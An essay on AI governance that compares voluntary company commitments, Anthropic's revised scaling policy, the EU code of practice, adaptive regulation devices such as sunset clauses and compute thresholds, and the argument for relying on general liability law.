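*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators that use the commitments' own wording, for a total of 480 scores. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the items and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

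The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that area as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the lower figure fits the company scores they describe. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%, but many earned those points because they made no models that generate sound or images.

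A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might have excellent security that it prefers not to describe, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A high score does not prove that the promise changed what the company did. The companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. The study therefore measures disclosure more reliably than conduct. It does show a flaw in the commitments, because the White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

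### Anthropic revises its own rules

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first framework of its kind from an AI company. The policy tied safeguards to a model's abilities, so Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protections if, for example, a model became able to help people make biological weapons. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind.

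In February 2026 the company removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as security that could withstand the most capable state hackers.

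According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also argued that less careful developers could take the lead if it paused alone. It further argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission would trigger costly measures or a pause.

Anthropic kept the protections it already had. It moved some of the more demanding ones into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also published a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding.

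Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and some have concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also note that the promise was always weaker than it looked, because an escape clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was pressing ahead without equivalent ones. The clause was narrow at first and broader from the policy's second version. On balance, they prefer an openly revised policy to a promise Anthropic would not have kept.

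Anthropic issued eight versions of the policy in the 32 months between September 2023 and May 2026, less time than the EU took to pass the AI Act. The company could add risk reports quickly, but it could also drop the pause quickly, without the public vote a legislature would need to repeal a law.

### Does soft law keep hard law away?

Sceptics suspect that companies make voluntary promises to avoid regulation, and supporters of soft law partly agree. *Soft law 2.0* lists avoiding rigid legal requirements among the reasons companies take part, citing video game publishers, who created their own rating system to prevent government intervention. Hadfield and Clark (Clark works at Anthropic) object that relying on industry standards creates a "democratic deficit". Deciding how much risk to people's health or livelihoods to accept for greater efficiency is a political choice, and voters cannot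 remove the companies that make it.

Marchant replies that the realistic alternative to soft law is often no rule at all. In the Carnegie Council essay, he recalls discussions fifteen years earlier in which some people insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote, so rejecting voluntary measures until one passed would have left the country without any rules specific to nanotechnology for all that time.

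The voluntary schemes may have reduced the pressure on Congress to act, which weakens the example. Marchant's reply is convincing when no bill has a serious chance of passing, but much less so when legislators are close to a binding rule and companies offer promises instead. He also concedes that AI is a difficult case. Companies readily follow a standard that makes their products work together, but they have less reason to follow one that costs them money, such as a rule against manipulating users.

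### From voluntary code to legal duty

Soft law can also become a basis for hard law. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund say these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic can still rewrite its policy, but it must now have a published framework.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models shows how a voluntary document can acquire legal force. Independent experts drafted it in about nine months, and the European Commission published it in July 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused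 to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Companies may choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's duties apply either way. A signatory can point to the code to show that it meets them. Meta, which did not sign, has to show this by other means, and the Commission has said that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the Commission could, from August 2026, fine any provider that breached its duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

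A company that refuses to sign therefore loses a convenient way to prove compliance and gets no exemption. The Common Sense Initiative lacked this kind of threat. The code was also ready in time for the duties on general-purpose models to begin on schedule, whereas the Act's high-risk duties were delayed. But the experts could work quickly because legislators had already spent years settling what the law would require.

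## Adaptive regulation and the case for relying on general law

Soft law is easy to revise but hard to enforce, and most statutes are the reverse. Adaptive regulation tries to make binding rules easier to revise. Legislators pass an enforceable rule and, in the same law, arrange for someone to monitor the rule's effects, review it and revise it as the facts change.

### A cycle borrowed from ecology

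Under adaptive regulation, a regulator sets a rule based on its best current estimate, compares the results with what it expected, revises the rule if the estimate was wrong, and repeats the process. Ecologists developed this method to manage forests and fisheries, calling it adaptive management, and the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling edited the founding book on it in 1978. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) propose applying its principles to AI.

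US duck hunting rules go through the full cycle of adaptive regulation. Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used several competing models of how hunting affects mallards to predict the next year's population. After each annual survey, it gives more weight to the models that came closest and uses the new weights to set the next season's rules. This works because officials can count ducks every year, they broadly agree on what they want, and the effects of a mistake usually last one season. A regulator of hiring software could count rejected applicants in much the same way. But there is no comparable agreed measure of safety for the most capable AI models.

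In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen published a survey of American environmental, health and safety rules. They looked for "planned adaptation", meaning programmes that both revise their rules when new knowledge appears and take steps to produce that knowledge. They found few, and one of the clearest was the federal system of air quality limits, with its reviews every five years.

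J. B. Ruhl, an American scholar of environmental law, had already explained why agencies avoid the method. Under administrative law, an agency is expected to do its analysis before it acts, then defend a finished decision in court. An agency that revised a rule every two years would have to repeat the analysis and the public comment each time, and each revision would give opponents another chance to sue. Officials who have seen ossification slow a single rule therefore have good reason to decide once and not revisit the decision.

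Judges have some reason to be strict, though, because an agency can promise to adapt later in order to avoid a decision now. In 2007 a federal court rejected a plan to protect the delta smelt, a small Californian fish, from the pumps that supply water to farms and cities. The plan provided for monitoring, and for meetings if the fish were in trouble, but it did not commit anyone to a definite action.

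### How the devices fail

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in December 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because Congress had not agreed on an extension. The deadline forced legislators to return to the subject, but it could not make them study how the provisions had worked.

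Scheduled reviews avoid that cliff edge. In 1990 California's Air Resources Board required the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold in the state emission-free by 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003, which in practice meant battery cars. The board planned to review progress every two years. In 1996 batteries were still expensive and gave cars a short range, so the board dropped the targets for the years before 2003. In 1998 it let carmakers meet part of the remaining target with very clean petrol cars. It rewrote the programme in 2001, and again in 2003 after carmakers sued and a federal judge blocked the 2001 version.

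Most of these changes were reasonable responses to what the board had learned about batteries. But the reviews may have slowed the progress they were supposed to measure, because a carmaker that expected the next review to weaken the target had less reason to invest in meeting it, and one that had invested early could lose its advantage.

Legislators can also assign the learning to an independent body. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't require anyone to make them. Around 1970, it began urging railways to install automatic train control. Congress made the technology compulsory on many lines only in 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people.

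Delegated powers let an executive body change parts of a law without a new statute. This makes changes quick, but a later official can cancel them quickly too. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave federal agencies wide discretion over how to carry it out, and President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

### Who may redefine a covered model

Two AI laws differ on who may update a technical definition. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and it places extra duties on the providers of such models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall" amend this threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object and can extend that period by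 another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it. Reuel and Undheim were mistaken when they criticised the Act for having no provision to update the threshold.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The state's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, and legislators would have to pass a bill to make them. Such a bill would normally take effect the following January, so a recommendation made at the deadline would be unlikely to change the law before 2028.

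The European procedure is faster in theory. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief governments on a new threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026 it still had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold in the published text was still 10²⁵ in September.

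Meanwhile, the EU amended the Act by ordinary legislation. *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, dates the proposal to 19 November 2025, and the final regulation is dated 8 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments in full. They changed dozens of provisions in under eight months but left Article 51 as it was. Legislators finished this large revision while the Commission was still considering whether to use its quicker power to change one number.

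The Commission may have thought a change unwise, because it isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, report that the computation used to train AI models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. Three more years of such growth would multiply it by 64 to 125. A threshold that covered only the largest models of 2023 would have to rise to roughly 10²⁷ to do the same in 2026. But better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same computation, so a threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger should fall.

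France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the burden on local firms. Where to set it is a political choice as well as a technical one. California leaves that choice to elected legislators, which adds a delay of about a year.

### Automatic triggers and private regulators

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, thinks the AI Act's whole design is flawed. In *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, he objects that nobody continuously monitors the Act's effects, that delegated acts are slow and often politicised, and that the Commission is a bottleneck because it controls the revision process. He also thinks a broad definition of AI does not make the law future-proof, as the late addition of general-purpose models showed. In 2025, when former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi was calling for a pause, Schrepel argued that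 delaying rigid rules would not improve them. Raposo makes the same complaint about the 2026 postponement.

Schrepel proposes that laws require the collection of data on their own results and set thresholds that trigger a revision. If reported incidents or the compliance costs of small companies rose above a certain level, legislators or regulators would have to reopen the rules. Kolt and colleagues observe that prominent AI frameworks provide for change without specifying what information should prompt it. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because even very detailed rules can't anticipate everything. Choosing the trigger would be hard. Reported incidents can rise because a technology has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because companies report more honestly. Companies that supply the cost figures would also have a reason to inflate them. Even when a trigger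 forces a timely review, politicians may not agree on the outcome.

Hadfield and Clark would move more of the work of regulating outside government. In their "regulatory markets", a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars or no unjustified disparity in hiring. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve that outcome. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete for their business.

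A private regulator of banks might, for example, sample transactions automatically and test the banks' AI systems as they run. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to lead private regulators to invest in tools like this, which they think governments are unlikely to build. One regulator could also hold licences in several countries. The government would need to revise its target only when its goals changed, while the regulators kept their methods up to date.

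The main danger is capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. A company choosing its own regulator may prefer a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that issued securities also paid for the ratings. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to audit the regulators and revoke licences. That should work best for harms that are frequent enough to count. An auditor can compare rates of hiring discrimination after a year, but ten years without a rare catastrophe would be little evidence of which regulator was better at preventing one.

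### The case for doing less

All these proposals assume that new technology needs new rules. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that it usually doesn't, because general legal standards against negligence, fraud and defamation already cover most of the harm AI can do. He thinks courts should adapt these standards case by case.

A chatbot might invent a crime and attribute it to a real person. Liability for defamation depends on whether someone culpably published a false statement, and the law has never required that a human compose the words. In 1983 a Georgia court applied defamation law to a telephone company that had misprinted a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same logic, an AI company would be liable if a careless design produced the statement, or if the company went on publishing it after learning it was false.

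Self-driving cars are a harder case because a victim may be unable to say which part of an opaque system went wrong. Dickinson replies that courts have faced this problem before. They can impose liability without fault, or presume negligence when an accident would not ordinarily happen without it. In the litigation over Toyotas that accelerated by themselves, a court let a claim proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the exact software bug.

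Dickinson argues that technology-specific statutes do harm of their own. Legislators know too little about a new technology to write good rules for it, so they depend on the largest companies for advice. Industry lobbyists worked to shape the definitions in California's 2018 privacy law, and small firms bore proportionally higher compliance costs. He concedes that the law still gave users real new rights.

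His main cautionary example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to punish people who broke into sensitive computers, mainly the government's. In 1996 it extended the law to any computer used in interstate commerce, which came to mean almost every machine connected to the internet. The Act also punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access". That phrase affected few people when computers were rare, but once office workers commonly used them, prosecutors and employers could read it as covering an employee who checked personal email against company policy.

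The Supreme Court narrowed the phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a licence plate database for a private purpose, against his department's rules. The justices held, by six votes to three, that he had not broken the Act because he was entitled to use the database. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information that is off limits to them, and their motive is irrelevant.

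The story supports Dickinson's claim that special statutes age badly, but it reflects less well on the courts he wants to rely on. Lower courts disagreed about the phrase for years, and the Supreme Court didn't settle its meaning until 35 years after Congress wrote it. General law had also worked poorly against hacking before such statutes existed. British prosecutors charged two men with forgery for breaking into the Prestel information service. The House of Lords ruled in 1988 that this was not forgery, and Parliament passed a computer misuse law two years later.

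### Rules, standards and neutral drafting

Dickinson's preference for general law draws on an older distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow pointed out that rules take more work to write, because legislators must settle their content in advance, while standards take more work to apply, because drivers, police and judges must decide what they mean in each case. Montana tried a daytime standard of "reasonable and prudent" speed from 1995 until its supreme court struck it down in 1998 as too vague.

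A rule is worth the effort of writing if it will govern many similar cases. Rapid change makes that less likely, which is the best reason to prefer standards for AI. But a standard becomes clear only as courts decide cases, and by the time they have ruled on one generation of a technology, companies may have moved on to the next. The judges in the Microsoft antitrust case noted this problem in 2001. Until a standard becomes clear, large companies with good lawyers can handle the uncertainty better than small ones can.

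A technology-neutral rule, written about conduct or effects, seems to offer both certainty and durability. Lyria Bennett Moses argues that neutral wording can help a law last, but that drafters can only picture the technologies they know, so their assumptions get into the text anyway. Congress tried to write the 1976 Copyright Act neutrally but did not foresee the disputes over home video recorders and, later, streaming. Bennett Moses also accepts that legislators should sometimes name a technology when it creates a unique problem.

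British law on embryos supports her. A 1990 statute defined an embryo partly by fertilisation, the only way anyone made one at the time. Cloning involves no fertilisation, so a court held in November 2001 that the statute did not cover cloned embryos. Within three weeks, Parliament banned placing them in a woman. In 2003 the House of Lords decided that the 1990 statute had covered cloned embryos after all, because they fell within its purpose. The judges eventually adapted the old law, as Dickinson would hope, but Parliament's narrow ban filled the gap until then.

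### Harms that courts reach too late

Dickinson wants legal responses to come "after the harm, not before the idea". Liability can still prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care. For that to work, victims must be able to show who hurt them, and the company must be able to pay. Both are often possible after a libel or a car accident. But good applicants rejected by a hiring tool may never learn why they were turned down, and a company can't pay in full for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

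The history of American drug law shows the harm that waiting to regulate can do. In 1937 a company dissolved a drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing the product for safety. More than 100 people died. The law did not require safety tests, and the Food and Drug Administration could act only because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't. The following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

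Dickinson notes that the same agency now has an incentive to be too cautious, because the public blames it for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices patients who suffer while a good one awaits approval. Licensing AI would have the same serious drawback. This is a reason to reserve advance approval for products that can do grave harm, but a weak reason to abandon it for those products.

Some harms also grow while a court waits for evidence. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with epidemics, in which closing borders helps most at the start, when officials know least, and may achieve little once the disease has spread. If many firms use the same trading software, a flaw in it could cause losses across a market before anyone files a claim. A court can order a company to stop before harm occurs, but a plaintiff usually has to show that a specific injury is imminent, which is difficult when nobody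 can predict how systems will interact.

Kolt and colleagues argue from analogy, and they don't show how often AI failures will spread in this way. Where failures stay local and money can compensate for the harm, Dickinson's approach remains attractive. Even then, plaintiffs need evidence that AI companies usually hold. The AI Act and SB 53 require certain developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties are specific to AI, but they don't tell companies how to build their models, and they could give courts better facts for applying general law.
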